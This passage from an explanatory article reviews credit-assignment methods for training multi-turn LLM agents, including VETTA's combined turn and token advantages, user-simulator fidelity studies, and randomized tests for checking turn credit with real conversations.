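VETTA provides a different kind of evidence, because it divides credit without any extra rewards. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic to make two estimates: the expected result before each turn, and the expected result before each token within the turn. The credit for a token is

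token credit = turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in that turn)

The turn advantage sets the average credit for a message, and the centered part moves credit between its words. This is the same idea as in EIBench, one level further down. On a simulated shopping site where only complete success earned a reward, a small model gave these results:

| Credit used in training | Success rate |
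|---|---|
| Token advantage only | 67.4% |
| Turn advantage only | 59.8% |
| Both, added directly | 55.0% |
| Turn advantage plus centered token advantage | 72.8% |

Every row uses the same task reward, so denser feedback can't explain the differences. Random variation between training runs might explain some of them. A separate run with turn credit only, in which the critic learned nothing about tokens, reached 68.0%. The error margins Chen and colleagues report for their main results come from testing the same trained model several times, so they don't measure how much training runs vary.

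Across household tasks, shopping, box-pushing puzzles and science experiments, VETTA had the highest overall success rate of the methods tested. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 95.5% of household tasks, slightly more than the 94.3% for turn-level credit alone. A critic with two of the original model's 28 layers did better than the full one and cut the critic's computing time by about 90%. None of these tasks requires the critic to predict a person's reaction, so conversations may need a larger critic.

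*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares an action with what other attempts achieved from similarly worded situations, giving more weight to closer matches. It uses neither a critic nor re-running. A small model trained this way succeeded on 90.6% of household tasks, compared with 70.3% under GRPO, and training took about 1% longer. Similar wording is a less reliable guide in a support conversation, where "it's working now" and "it's not working now" differ by one word.

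### Real users are harder to simulate

Running more continuations makes a re-run less noisy, but it doesn't correct for a simulated user who behaves differently from real ones. Suppose a clarifying question leads to 4.5 stars if the customer answers it properly and 3 stars otherwise, while guessing the fault without asking leads to 4 stars. If 60% of real customers answer properly, the question averages 3.9 stars, slightly worse than guessing. If 95% of simulated customers do, it averages about 4.4 and looks clearly better, and more re-runs would only make the trainer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

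In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with different simulated users to measure how much the simulator matters. They had 283 people compare the resulting assistants while writing blog posts, stories or personal statements. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

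| Assistant | Judges' score with the role-played user | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | – |
| Trained with the role-played user | 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the WildChat user | 88.7 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants looked equally good in conversations with the role-played user, but with people, the one trained with that user was no better than before training. The role-played user was too cooperative and predictable. Using a larger model for it didn't produce a significantly better assistant, though using a larger version of the WildChat user did. The training gave each conversation one score, so the failure had nothing to do with how credit was divided between turns. Turn credit estimated with the role-played user would have had the same weakness.

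*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also found that fully simulated participants behaved differently from people. Its experiment therefore used the real conversation, with one of the human participant's messages rewritten, and examined the assistant's next reply. This works because the assistant is a program that can be run twice on the same conversation. Someone training a dialogue model needs the opposite experiment, in which the assistant's message changes and the person responds again.

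### Checking credit with real conversations

Researchers can estimate what a turn changed by randomizing messages across people. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that if a researcher randomly chooses the message at some point in a conversation, comparing the outcomes gives the effect of that message at that point. This effect is local, so it may differ in conversations that have gone another way. For example, a friendly reply may help when the user is cooperative and do nothing when the user is hostile.

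*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) shows that researchers can run experiments inside real conversations. People discussed politics in pairs, and a language model suggested ways for a randomly selected group to rephrase their messages. The partners of people who received suggestions reported better conversations. The paper also estimates effects separately by how long people stayed, but those estimates are valid only if the suggestions didn't influence who stayed.

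*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) compares simple and more careful estimates of the effects of crisis counselors' general habits, rather than their individual turns. It uses a simulated experiment to assess the benefit of assigning counselors differently. No study yet seems to have estimated the credit for individual turns and then checked the estimates by randomizing those turns with real users.

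The internet provider could run a randomized test. When the system has two plausible replies, it would record the critic's prediction for each, then pick one at random. If about 60% of conversations succeed, roughly 1,500 conversations per reply would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. As in any holdout test, the results would include customers who leave immediately.

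Repeating this for a few dozen pairs of replies would show whether larger predicted differences go with larger real ones. The pairs should include some for which the critic predicts no difference, because otherwise the test can't find useful messages that the critic scores no higher than the alternative.
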